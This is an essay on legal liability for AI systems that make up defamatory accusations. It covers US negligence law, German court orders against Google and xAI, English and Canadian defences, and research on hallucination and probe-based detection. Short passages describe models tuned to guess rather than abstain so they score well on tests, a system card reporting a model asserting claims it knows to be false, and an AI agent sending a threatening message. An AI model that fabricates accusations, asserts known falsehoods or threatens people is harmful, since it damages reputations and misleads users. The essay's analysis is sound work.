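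Volokh also suggests that the model automatically recheck any answer that seems to allege misconduct. He had asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, for ten American law professors with criminal convictions. One entry described a professor who had supposedly faced plagiarism allegations but no conviction. When Volokh asked for more detail, ChatGPT withdrew the allegations and apologised. Users who didn't ask would have gone on believing the allegations.

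This is weak evidence that rechecking works, because when Riehl kept asking ChatGPT about the embezzlement suit, it invented more details. Asking the same model again may only lengthen the mistake. Checking the answer against a court record or a linked article seems more promising, and current chatbots can often search the web.

Volokh found that OpenAI's hundred-page report on GPT-4 described testing for hateful content, advice on self-harm and instructions for violence, but did not mention libel, defamation or reputation. He thought it might be unreasonable to work so hard to prevent offensive speech that the Constitution protects while ignoring libel, which it does not. After the suits by Walters, Battle and Wolf River, a large developer could hardly argue that it was unaware of the risk. Reasonable testing would presumably include questions about private people, such as electricians,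 because a model may make errors about them even if it answers correctly about senators.

A warning is a weaker precaution here than for most dangerous products. A chainsaw buyer can read the label and protect himself, but a warning on a chatbot protects Keller only if it makes his neighbour doubt the answer. One Wolf River overview carried the note "Generative AI is experimental. For legal advice, consult a professional." According to the complaint, readers could see it only after clicking "Show more". A customer choosing an installer was not looking for legal advice, and the note would have given him no reason to suspect that the lawsuit did not exist. Quinn Emanuel advises developers to warn users particularly when a model lacks access to the information they want. Readers would then at least know which answers to distrust.

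A company can correct an accusation much more easily once somebody has complained, because its staff then know which name to look for. It may reasonably fail to anticipate a false story about an Isanti solar installer, yet be quite unreasonable to leave the story in place after receiving a letter about it. Bot Mutiny quotes James Keene's allegation that Google "failed to take reasonable steps". That allegation would not by itself be enough for a public figure, but Keller could win with it if he proved it and showed that he was injured.

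Users can be careless too. Haynes Boone imagines a newspaper reporter who asks a chatbot about a college football player and prints, without checking, that he was arrested for drink-driving. The arrest was real, but it involved another player with the same name. The reporter had only one sentence to check and a professional duty to check it, so a jury could easily find her negligent. Whether the developer was also negligent would depend on what it had done to prevent the chatbot from confusing people who share a name.

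### What the Hand formula measures

American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the worker responsible for it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on board. He reasoned that the answer depends on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of harm without it (P), and the size of the loss if the harm occurs (L). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

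B < P × L.

| Term | For the barge | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| **B**, the burden | Keeping a worker on board during working hours | Building and running a safeguard, slower answers, and the true answers that it blocks |
| **P**, the probability | The chance that the barge breaks loose with nobody there to help | The chance of a false accusation that the safeguard would have prevented |
| **L**, the loss | Damage to the barge, its cargo and other vessels | Lost work or contracts, humiliation and distress for the person accused |

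The first complication is that a safeguard works on every answer, so its total cost has to be compared with the harm from all the false accusations it would prevent. If a company counts its engineers' salaries for a whole year, it must also count the harm prevented over that year. So a developer can't justify omitting a safeguard just by arguing that a false accusation in any one answer is a remote risk.

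Multiplying the loss by the model's overall error rate is also a mistake, because no safeguard catches everything. If a check stops half of the false accusations, only that half counts in its favour. A second check at the same price might stop very few of the rest, so leaving it out could be reasonable. A plaintiff therefore has to name a particular precaution, not just point out that errors remained.

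The loss is the hardest term to estimate. A false claim that someone was convicted of a crime may lead one person to lose a job, while another never notices it, and the developer has to choose safeguards before knowing whom the model will accuse. A fair estimate would use the average harm across everyone at risk. But jurors will see only one plaintiff, probably someone who suffered badly, and may judge the risk by what happened to him.

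Part of the burden of a safeguard falls on users, who lose the true answers it blocks. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis of liability for developers, though most scholars have preferred other approaches. One advantage Ramakrishnan sees in negligence over stricter rules is that it takes into account benefits to people other than the developer. Under strict liability, a developer pays for every false accusation but collects only part of what its true answers are worth to the public, so it may withhold answers that do more good than harm.

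Judges seldom read the formula to jurors and usually tell them only to ask what a reasonable person or company would have done. Still, both sides can tell from the formula what evidence to bring.

### Product liability or ordinary negligence?

Nina Brown prefers to treat a defamatory chatbot as a defective product. In a Jotwell review of Brown's *Bots Behaving Badly*, law professor Margot Kaminski reports that Brown would find a design defect if a model's design "made it likely to generate defamatory statements". Brown's examples include training on data full of falsehoods, favouring sensational content over accurate content, doing nothing to reduce hallucinations, and releasing the model without testing it.

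Most of these are also examples of ordinary carelessness, so Keller would gain little by suing under product liability instead. It might even hurt his case, because he would have to persuade the court that a chatbot's answers are a product and overcome the economic loss doctrine, which often bars product liability claims for purely financial losses. Brown thinks neither obstacle is serious, but Wolf River's losses are almost entirely financial, and libel law compensates such losses without requiring either argument.

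The label would matter more to public figures. Kaminski calls Brown's approach "a sort of hack" for getting around actual malice. She doubts whether it would survive the U.S. Supreme Court's emphasis on state of mind in *Counterman*, though she sees some room for it in the Court's reasoning. The Court's earlier decision in Jerry Falwell's suit against *Hustler* is more discouraging. It required Falwell to prove actual malice even though he sued for emotional distress, because the harm came from what the magazine had published about a public figure. A senator who called a chatbot's accusation a design defect would probably have to prove actual malice too.

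Jane Bambauer's *Negligent AI Speech* deals with physical injuries, such as poisoning when a user eats a mushroom that a chatbot wrongly called edible. A court must decide whether the developer owed the injured person a duty of care before asking whether the developer was careless. Kaminski explains that Bambauer compares chatbots with books, whose publishers have escaped liability for mistakes about mushrooms, and with professional advisers, who owe a greater duty. The question of duty is easier in libel because publishers have always had to answer to people they falsely accuse, even though they may owe nothing to readers injured by their mistakes.

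Bambauer also offers a "useful, if strained" comparison with parents who fail to supervise "wandering precocious children". The comparison helps with Keller's case because it directs attention to what the developer did to find and reduce recurring harms. Even parents who cannot predict everything a child will do can be expected to respond once the neighbours complain about broken windows.

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but make two changes to it. One would extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. Libel plaintiffs can already recover for such injuries, so this change would help them less than someone like Ruth Amin, who was frightened but not physically hurt by a machine-written message.

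His other proposal borrows the malfunction doctrine from product liability. If the steering of a new car fails on a straight road, the driver may be able to reach a jury without identifying the faulty part. Ramakrishnan would similarly let a plaintiff reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model behaved much like a person committing an intentional wrong or a crime, or if it clearly fell short of the safe performance people may legitimately expect. This might have saved Walters's case, at least on the issue of negligence.

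The comparison with steering is imperfect because steering rarely fails unless something is wrong with the car, whereas even a carefully built model sometimes invents an accusation. An invented accusation alone is therefore poor evidence of carelessness, and a jury that treated it as sufficient would come close to imposing the liability without fault that *Gertz* forbids. The doctrine would become more convincing as hallucinations become rarer, because an invented accusation would then suggest more strongly that the developer had skipped some ordinary precaution.

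### Volokh's doubts about *Gertz*

Although Volokh proposed ways of applying the negligence standard of *Gertz* to chatbots, he is unsure that courts should extend it to the design of an AI model. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, he points out that the Court was thinking about suits over individual stories. A reporter worried about a story can recheck its facts, but an AI company might not be able to do this for each answer. Reporters also know when they are writing about a senator and can then rely on the actual-malice rule. Volokh doubts that a model could reliably tell public figures from private ones, so a developer afraid of negligence suits might make the model's answers about both more timid.

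He also worries about the cost of the lawsuits themselves. Each side would hire experts, jurors would struggle to tell good testimony from bad, and even a company that won would pay heavily. OpenAI could afford this, but a new competitor might be unable to buy insurance. One possible response is to limit negligent-design claims to physical injury and property damage, on the ground that a car crash is worse than a damaged reputation.

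Some of this is out of date. A developer can now have software check an accusation against its sources before the user sees it, which is much closer to a reporter's second look at a story than anything available in 2023. Current models can also easily identify a sitting senator, though the status of someone like Keene, who is a public figure only for certain purposes, can puzzle judges. The worry about legal costs still holds, especially for vague claims that a model should have been better. Volokh seems most comfortable with claims that a company failed to check quotations or web addresses.

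He calls the question "a hard call" and presents the other side by quoting Justice White, who observed that businesses outside the news media have to pay for the damage they cause. That seems a fair reply on behalf of Wolf River, which sells solar panels. If a badly fitted panel fell on a customer's car, nobody would excuse the firm because lawsuits discourage innovation in solar power.

### Can the leading companies set their own standard?

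In *Walters*, OpenAI relied on evidence that it led the industry, and Quinn Emanuel expects other developers to defend themselves by proving "robust, industry-consistent mitigation measures". The objection to this defense is that it would let a handful of companies decide what counts as reasonable. If none of them checked accusations against the linked pages, each could cite the others to show that not checking was normal.

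Hand rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that the crews might have avoided if they had had working radios to receive weather forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held these owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device and courts must decide for themselves what care requires. Industry practice is only evidence of reasonable care, so a company can be careless even if it takes more care than its competitors.

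In practice the industry may have more influence than this suggests. A plaintiff needs someone to explain which precaution was missing and what it would have cost, and many people with that knowledge work for developers. Keller's lawyers could gather some evidence without them by putting the same questions about private people to several chatbots and comparing the results. If a competitor's chatbot responded that it had found no record of a conviction, while this one regularly invented convictions, the jury would have an example of a workable alternative. The developer could answer that the competitor's chatbot refuses too many legitimate questions, and the lawyers could test that as well.

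Lawmakers and legal scholars have begun to address AI liability more generally. The American Law Institute, which publishes the *Restatements*, began a project in 2024 on principles of civil liability for AI. The principles do not bind courts, but judges often consult the institute's work. California's section 1714.46 stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy but leaves the ordinary standard of care in place.

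The most useful evidence for Keller would probably be the developer's own test results, which may give developers a reason not to test that better legal rules can't remove. Ramakrishnan warns that potential liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks, and argues for regulation that would let government bodies or neutral experts make sure they investigate. Negligence law gives companies some reason to investigate, because failing to consider a risk can be evidence against them. Volokh cites *Gonzalez v. Autoliv*, a 2007 California decision that treated a manufacturer's failure to consider a kind of injury as relevant to whether its design was defective. But a company's lawyers might still find it easier to defend a failure to measure how often a model invents convictions than to defend a high measured rate.

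## What happens in countries that ask less about fault?

If Keller lived in Munich, he could ask a court to stop the chatbot from repeating its accusation without proving that anyone at the company was careless. In England or Canada, he could claim damages without that proof, and the company would have to establish a defence. But Canada's Criminal Code punishes only a person who "knowingly" utters or conveys a threat, and German prosecutors must prove intent in threat cases. The message that Neil's agent sent to Ruth Amin would be about as hard to prosecute in either country as in the United States.

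### A publisher accused of running a scam

Verlagshaus24 is the online shop of a Munich publishing house. In early 2026, Google's search box suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam", when people typed the shop's name. On January 20, an AI Overview for that search began with "Yes", followed by claims that the shop was known for dubious business practices, tricked customers into subscriptions, demanded money from people who had already paid, and kept changing its name to make itself hard to trace. It also included a warning to be extremely careful. Six days later, another version added the claim that the shop charged people for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls they could not remember.

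The AI had apparently confused the publisher with other businesses. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that concerned a different company and did not mention the publisher. On February 2 the publisher and a subsidiary emailed Google a lawyer's letter. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on February 10 still produced much the same accusations.

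On May 28 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), granted most of the interim injunction the two companies sought. The court forbade Google to repeat eight accusations against the publisher and seven against the subsidiary. For each breach, Google could be fined up to €250,000, or its managers could be detained for up to six months.

### Why the court treated the words as Google's own

German law separates those who cause a harm directly from those who only contribute to it. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that courts normally treat search engines as contributors, who are treated more leniently and have to act only after somebody notifies them of an obvious violation. Google argued that its overviews, too, merely gathered other people's information.

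The court disagreed because the overviews answered the question with their own wording and headings and included advice. They also contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, including the supposed connection with the other businesses. The court attributed the result to Google because Google had chosen to offer the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, had protected search engines mainly because people could not make sense of the internet without them and because a search company cannot reasonably investigate every page written by strangers. The Munich court found that neither reason applied to the overviews, since ordinary links already help people find their way around the internet and Google could at least compare an overview with the pages it cites. The court also noted that a more lenient rule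 would leave a gap, because the publisher could not sue any website over an invented connection that no website had made. Google argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but gave the court no evidence.

Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court compared the overview to a newspaper headline. German courts hold a newspaper liable for a headline that makes a complete accusation on its own, even if the article corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The overview was similarly complete and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Judge Cason, by contrast, counted Riehl's ability to check in OpenAI's favour. A chatbot with a warning under its text box might do slightly better in Munich than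 the overviews did, but the court's point about usefulness would still count against it.

The decision does not settle whether Google is liable for a false overview from the moment it appears. The court said one might consider requiring Google to check an overview only after a complaint, but it did not need to decide because the publisher had complained by email and through the form. A company that learned of an accusation only when the lawsuit arrived could therefore still argue that it had no earlier duty to check. The court did refuse to limit Google's duty to obvious violations.

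### Who had to prove the truth?

Because most of the accusations were damaging, the court required Google to show that they were true. For an interim order, it relied on documents and sworn statements instead of a full trial. The publisher supplied a sworn statement that it had no connection with the other businesses. Google produced customer reviews, some complaining about unfriendly service and paid subscriptions that never arrived. The court held that reviews by unknown users did not establish the facts, and that Google had adopted the complaints by building its own statements on them.

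This part of the ruling could deprive readers of some useful information. A customer choosing a magazine subscription may want to know that other customers are unhappy, even if nobody can prove each complaint. Google can still link to the reviews, and an overview might be safer if it attributed complaints to reviewers instead of presenting them as its own.

The court refused two of the publisher's requests. It would not forbid the statement that the publisher worked with a debt collection company, because the statement was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it and the publisher had not shown that it was false. It also would not forbid the statement that the publisher sold subscriptions by dubious means. The court said that neither overview said this, and that it was at most a conclusion readers might draw, which the court could not ban because the constitution protects opinion.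 This is puzzling because the first overview, reproduced in the judgment, ends with almost exactly those words.

The court accepted that Google could in principle rely on freedom of expression, and weighed that freedom against the publisher's reputation. It gave Google's freedom of expression little weight because an algorithm had produced the text. The overview did not express anyone's conviction, and offering it was mainly a business activity. The false facts behind the criticism weakened Google's position further. Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026) repeats a common error when it reports that the court found AI statements to have no free speech protection.

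So the lack of a human author hurt the defendant but did not hurt the publisher, because German courts interpret a statement as a reasonable audience would, whatever the speaker intended. American courts, which have not settled whether model output is protected speech, could conceivably take the same approach.

### Grok's claim about Campact

A Hamburg court had reached a similar result eight months earlier, in a case about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On August 6, 2025, Grok replied to a user on X with a list of German organisations that it described as heavily dependent on state funding. According to the list, Campact, a campaigning association, got a high share of its money from federal funds. Campact denies receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that Campact does not even have the tax advantages that German law gives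 some associations.

On September 23, LG Hamburg (2025) ordered the company not to repeat the claim, again with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* identifies the defendant as xAI. The court decided without an oral hearing, partly because the post was still online. As in Munich, the company had to show that the damaging claim was true. It had a chance to respond but offered nothing on this point.

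The court saw no reason to think that X users would discount a statement because it was AI-generated. It reasoned that users would give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok's output described them as based on facts. That description was relevant because it could affect what readers believed, whereas the supposed confession that Starbuck got from Google's chatbot was poor evidence of Google's motives. The court held that xAI had adopted the statement by presenting it on an account it ran.

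The order covers all of this in a few short paragraphs. Because xAI did not defend the truth of the claim, the order is a weaker test of the law than the Munich judgment. It still indicates that the reasoning can apply to a chatbot's public replies as well as to search summaries. It offers less guidance on private chats, where the company presents the answer to only one person.

### An order to stop and a claim for money

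German courts can issue these orders without finding fault because they apply a property rule to reputation by analogy. Section 1004 of the Civil Code lets a landowner make a neighbour stop interfering with his land even if the neighbour was not careless. In a reputation case, there must be an unlawful interference and a risk that it will happen again.

In the Munich case, Google said there was no longer a risk of repetition because its system had revised the overview. Newer versions even warned readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious business. The court disagreed because the algorithms might produce the old accusations again. Google could have removed the risk by signing an undertaking to pay a penalty for any repetition, but had not. A rule aimed at repetition suits language models rather well, because they may repeat an accusation even after it has been removed.

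Damages do require fault. Section 823 of the Civil Code makes a person pay for harm caused intentionally or negligently, so a German company with Wolf River's losses would face many of the same arguments about testing and safeguards as in Minnesota. Neither the Munich nor the Hamburg court awarded damages. A German court must also find a company at fault before fining it for breaching an order. A developer that did everything it reasonably could might therefore avoid a fine if the accusation reappeared, although the order would remain in force.

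The Munich court refused to limit its order to Germany, relying on European rules under which member states recognise each other's judgments. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that Google planned to appeal, and a spokesperson said the decision was "not yet final". There seems to be no appeal ruling yet.

The Federal Court of Justice may address the issue first in another case. According to Vetrugno, an appeal court in Hamm found a similar duty under unfair-competition law in May 2026 and allowed an appeal to the federal court. Vetrugno sees the German rulings as converging, but that may be too confident, because one of them, from Frankfurt, accepted such liability only in principle. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) compares the Munich judgment with a Berlin ruling from days later and describes an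 "emerging debate". SKW Schwarz, another law firm, compares two of the recent rulings and finds different approaches, though both courts considered whether the output counts as the provider's own statement.

### England and a wedding that had already happened

The English rule is much older. In *Cassidy v. Daily Mirror* (1929), a newspaper printed a photograph of a man with a woman and announced that they were engaged, as he had told the photographer. He was already married, and his wife sued because people who knew her would conclude that she had been living with him unmarried. She won although the newspaper knew nothing about her. Lord Justice Russell wrote that "liability for libel does not depend on the intention of the defamer".

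An English court would therefore not ask whether anyone at the company knew about the sentence on Keller's neighbour's screen. Even under strict liability, though, Keller could lose, because the Defamation Act 2013 requires a claimant to show that the statement caused serious harm to his reputation or is likely to do so. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, point out that a claim would now fail if nobody believed the accusation, whereas under the older law disbelief could only reduce the damages. They find no conclusive evidence that people disbelieve chatbots in general. Keller might have more trouble with the size of the audience, since one neighbour's coldness may not be serious enough harm, though losing a job probably would be.

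He would also have to prove that the company published the statement. In *Metropolitan International Schools v. Designtechnica* (2009), a search for a training company's name produced short extracts containing words such as "scam". The facts resemble those in the Munich case, but Mr Justice Eady held that Google was not a publisher, even after a complaint. The process was automatic and nobody reviewed the extracts. He also doubted that Google could simply "press a button" to stop the words reappearing.

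That reasoning would help a chatbot company, but Binns and Edwards consider the precedent questionable. In *Tamiz v. Google* (2013), England's Court of Appeal held that Google could become a publisher of material on its blogging service once it had received a complaint. A court in British Columbia followed Eady's approach, but an Australian court rejected it, reasoning that automated systems work as their owners intend. A language model also does more than the search engine in Eady's case, since it can compose an accusation that appears nowhere on the web.

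### Defences that assume a mind

The missing state of mind matters again when an English or Canadian company defends itself. Truth is the simplest defence, but the company must prove it, and it can't prove a conviction that never happened. Other defences require the company to show what it believed or how carefully it acted.

Section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996 protects some people in English law who innocently help to distribute a libel. The defendant must show that it was not the statement's author, editor or publisher, that it took reasonable care, and that it had no reason to believe it was contributing to a defamatory publication. Binns and Edwards treat this defence as available to authors, but the Act's wording excludes them. A developer might compare itself to a printer or broadcaster, which the Act does not treat as an author, editor or publisher in some circumstances. Even if that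 argument succeeded, the developer would have to explain how it could know about hallucinations and still have no reason to expect a libel, which Binns and Edwards think would be very hard.

The defence of honest opinion can protect criticism such as "this shop is dubious", but not an invented criminal conviction. In England the defence fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion. A claimant could argue that it fails when a machine wrote the criticism, because nobody at the developer had any opinion about the shop. In *WIC Radio v. Simpson* (2008), the Supreme Court of Canada asked instead whether anyone could honestly have expressed the opinion on the proved facts. A Canadian developer could meet that test without holding the opinion itself, though proof of malice would still defeat the defence.

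In an *Osgoode Hall Law Journal* article comparing the two countries, Wills warns that minor differences between old decisions may have significant consequences when a model generates the text. The defence of honest opinion seems to be a good example. Judges developed these rules for writers who have thought about their subject, and Wills argues that language models undermine such "common-sense assumptions".

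Both countries also protect some statements on matters of public interest. An English defendant must have reasonably believed that publishing the statement was in the public interest, which is hard to show if nobody knew about the statement. In *Grant v. Torstar* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada required the defendant to have tried diligently to verify the accusation. An automatic check against court records might count as diligence, but a general reduction in hallucinations probably would not, because the defence concerns the particular accusation. Keller is also a private man, so his supposed conviction may not be a matter of public interest.

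Qualified privilege covers communications between people with a duty or interest in giving and receiving the information, such as a former employer's reference. A landlord checking a tenant has a better claim to such an interest than a curious neighbour. It is unclear whether a company that sells answers to everyone has a corresponding interest in giving the information.

The most practical English defence may be an offer of amends, which includes a correction, an apology and compensation. If Keller refused a proper offer, he could win only by proving that the company knew, or had reason to believe, that the statement referred to him and was both false and defamatory. A developer that responded quickly would get much of the protection that a fault requirement gives it in America.

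### A fiddler's lawsuit in Ontario

Canada nearly had a test of these rules in 2026. Ashley MacIsaac, an award-winning fiddler from Cape Breton, learned in December 2025 that an AI Overview described him as a sex offender when a First Nation near Halifax confronted him with the summary and cancelled his concert. The First Nation later apologised. According to Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*, the summary falsely attributed several convictions to him, including sexual assault and luring a child over the internet. MacIsaac believes the information came from articles about another man with the same last name.

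He sued in Ontario in February for $1.5 million. Canadian libel law did not require him to prove fault, but he alleged that Google knew or should have known that its overviews could be wrong. Such allegations can still affect the amount of damages. He sought aggravated or punitive damages and argued that Google should not pay less just because software, rather than a human spokesperson, had made the accusation. He also complained that Google had neither apologised nor retracted the accusation.

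The case ended before a court could test any of this. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Powless, 2026) reports that a notice of discontinuance was filed on July 29, and *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (The Canadian Press, 2026) confirms that the suit is over. An earlier threat of litigation in Australia also produced no judgment. ChatGPT had falsely described Brian Hood, a mayor, as guilty in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose, but he apparently dropped his case in 2024. Suing a large American company is expensive even where the law favours claimants.

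### Which remedy would Keller want?

The table sets out Keller's position if the chatbot repeated the accusation to an employer, who then rejected his job application.

| Remedy | What Keller would have to prove | The company's most useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| **German order to stop** | An unlawful statement attributable to the company, and a risk of repetition | The accusation is true, or the company has signed an undertaking with a penalty |
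| **German damages** | The unlawful statement, intent or negligence, and his loss | It took reasonable care |
| **English damages** | Publication by the company, defamatory meaning and serious harm | It was not a publisher, or it made a proper offer of amends |
| **Canadian damages** | Publication by the company of defamatory words about him | It was not a publisher, or it was diligent on a matter of public interest |
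| **American damages** | A false and defamatory publication, fault and, if he proves only negligence, actual injury | It took reasonable care |

Binns and Edwards think that someone in Keller's position would usually care more about removing the accusation than about damages. The German order comes closest to providing that remedy. The publisher obtained its order less than four months after its first letter, long before most libel suits reach trial. English judges rarely forbid a statement before trial if the defendant says it can prove the statement true, and American judges are even more reluctant to restrain speech in advance. But an order can't repay the wages Keller lost, and it would come too late if the employer had already hired someone else.

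In Europe, Keller could also use data protection law, which gives people, but not companies like the Munich publisher, a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected or erased. A regulator can enforce this right, which may spare him the cost of a lawsuit. Binns and Edwards argue that the law covers models as well as their training data, though the Hamburg data protection authority holds that a model does not itself store personal data.

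### What companies have changed

There is little evidence so far that these legal systems have made companies redesign their products. The Munich overview improved before the court ruled, but overviews vary from one search to the next, so the complaint may not have been the cause. After MacIsaac's complaint became public, Google's Canadian office said only that it frequently changes its summaries and uses mistakes to improve the system. No company seems to have withdrawn its AI from Germany, England or Canada because of a libel claim.

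The clearest product change that Binns and Edwards describe followed a data protection request. In 2023 Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate, discovered that ChatGPT's answers described him as dead, and asked OpenAI to erase his data. By his account, OpenAI put a filter on his name that stopped ChatGPT from responding to prompts about him. The filter blocked the false claim, but it also blocked accurate answers about him. Hanff was not satisfied and demanded that OpenAI delete the underlying models, which it does not seem to have done.

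## How well can developers prevent threats and false accusations?

A filter on a name, like the one OpenAI reportedly put on Hanff's, is about the crudest tool a developer has. Better tools work differently for threats and false accusations. "I will hurt you" is alarming on its face, and a program that also has data on who is writing to whom has a fair chance of distinguishing a line in a crime novel from an email to Ruth Amin. "Martin Keller has a conviction for fraud" reads the same whether or not it is true, so the developer has to stop the model from making it up or check it against outside evidence before the neighbour reads it.

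### Why models invent facts about people

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them OpenAI researchers, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Their explanation starts with the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern links a name like Martin Keller to a birthday or a criminal record. For facts like these, the share that appears exactly once in the training text is a rough minimum for the error rate. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

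The proof goes through an easier task, which is sorting plausible sentences into valid ones and errors. Anyone can turn a language model into a sorter by checking whether it gives a sentence a high or a low probability. If the resulting sorter is poor, the model must also write errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid sentences, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is usually small after the first stage. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny and the minimum is meaningful. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether Keller has a conviction, |V|/|E| is about 1 and this version of the formula guarantees nothing (the paper has separate theorems for questions with few wrong answers). But an accusation that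 includes a court, a year and a punishment has many wrong versions, so |V|/|E| is small again.

A model could avoid all of these errors by always replying "I don't know". Developers do train models in the second stage to give that reply when they are unsure, but they also tune them to do well on tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, while "I don't know" scores none, so a model that always guesses will outscore one that replies "I don't know" when it is unsure.

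Suppose a test instead deducts *c* points for a wrong answer. Guessing then earns an average of *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). Guessing is therefore worthwhile above 50 percent confidence if the deduction is one point, and above 90 percent if it is nine. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a second-hand summary of an Anthropic system card (the report a developer publishes on a model's tests), describes factual tests that Anthropic scores as correct minus incorrect, which is a deduction of one point. This scoring discourages wild guesses, but it would still reward an accusation against Keller that was only slightly more likely to be true than false.

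The people who rate answers for training also contribute to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) says that they also prefer answers that agree with them. This may be why ChatGPT, after correctly telling Riehl that it couldn't open his link, dropped that statement when he pasted the link again.

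*The System Hallucination Scale* also cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. This limit matters less for defamation because a model can decline to answer questions about Keller, which makes it less useful as a reference but avoids defaming him.

### Familiar names switch off the default refusal

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced part of what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, when a user asks about a person. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can link to a concept. One group of features, active by default whenever a user asks something, pushes the model towards replying that it can't answer. An unfamiliar name strengthens these features. When the researchers asked which sport "Michael Batkin" plays, the model replied that it could find no record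 of him.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, a different group of features, linked to well-known people and topics, suppresses the default refusal, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers activated these features while asking about Batkin, the model named a sport, apparently at random.

The mechanism can fail without anyone interfering. The researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. His name had activated some of the "known" features, although the model could not reliably recall his papers. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model declined to answer. They often had to intervene forcefully to get such effects, so they have probably found only part of the mechanism.

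If larger models work similarly, the people most at risk are those whose names a model recognises but about whom it has learned little. This fits Lemley, whose name appeared near the words "trade secrets" often enough for a model to generate a false claim that he stole them. It might also fit Walters and Starbuck, who are well known to particular audiences. Keller could be safer than any of them, unless he shares his name with somebody in the news, because a famous namesake could stop the model from refusing to answer questions about either man. Something like this may have happened to Jeffery Battle, the aerospace educator, though Bing was summarising search results and may simply have combined pages about him and his namesake.

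### Is this anything like doubt?

Researchers can now measure activity inside models that is a little like the "serious doubts" that make a publisher reckless under *St. Amant*. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate from this activity whether a statement is true. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2023 work by Azaria and Mitchell, whose probes predicted truth better than the probability that the model gave to the words. A model can therefore word a statement confidently even when its internal activity suggests the statement may be false.

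Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) ran the most useful test for libel in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They had several open models write long, detailed answers, and Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, labelled each name, date and citation as supported or unsupported. They then trained probes to predict those labels from the models' internal activity as the words appeared. The best probes caught about 70 percent of the unsupported items while wrongly flagging 10 percent of the supported ones. Simpler measures of uncertainty, such as how much a model's answers vary when someone repeats the question, caught less than 40 percent.

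In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) reported less favorable results for probes. They tested seven small models on 500 trivia questions. For the five largest, the probability the model assigned to the words in its answer detected mistakes better than a probe did. The probe's main advantage was that it worked before the model had written anything. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) develops this idea by training a probe to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that the model will answer wrongly. The accuracy results may differ partly because of scale. Obeso and colleagues trained their main probes on about 25,000 answers and used models with up to 70 billion parameters, ten times the size of the largest that Roy and colleagues tested.

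A probe has to learn what to look for from labels that somebody else supplies, so a high score from it may not amount to serious doubt. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) describes probes that learn from outside checks during training and afterwards need only the model's internal activity.

Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model could spot fabrications in text written by another model nearly as well as in its own model's text. This makes the probe's score even harder to compare to doubt, because nobody else can discover a reporter's private doubts by reading the story. The score is more like an experienced editor's feeling that a passage sounds made up than like the writer's own doubt. *St. Amant* requires doubt about a statement, and an estimate that a question is likely to produce a wrong answer isn't yet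 such a doubt.

The "known" features are a better candidate, because changing them changes whether the model answers, somewhat as doubt affects whether a careful person answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, uses stronger wording. It reports that Mythos 5.1 follows instructions to assert "claims it knows to be false" more often than recent Claude models when it judges the claims to be fairly harmless. "Knows" here describes the model's behaviour in a test, although the phrase sounds like actual malice. The Keller case also differs because nobody had instructed the chatbot to lie about Keller.

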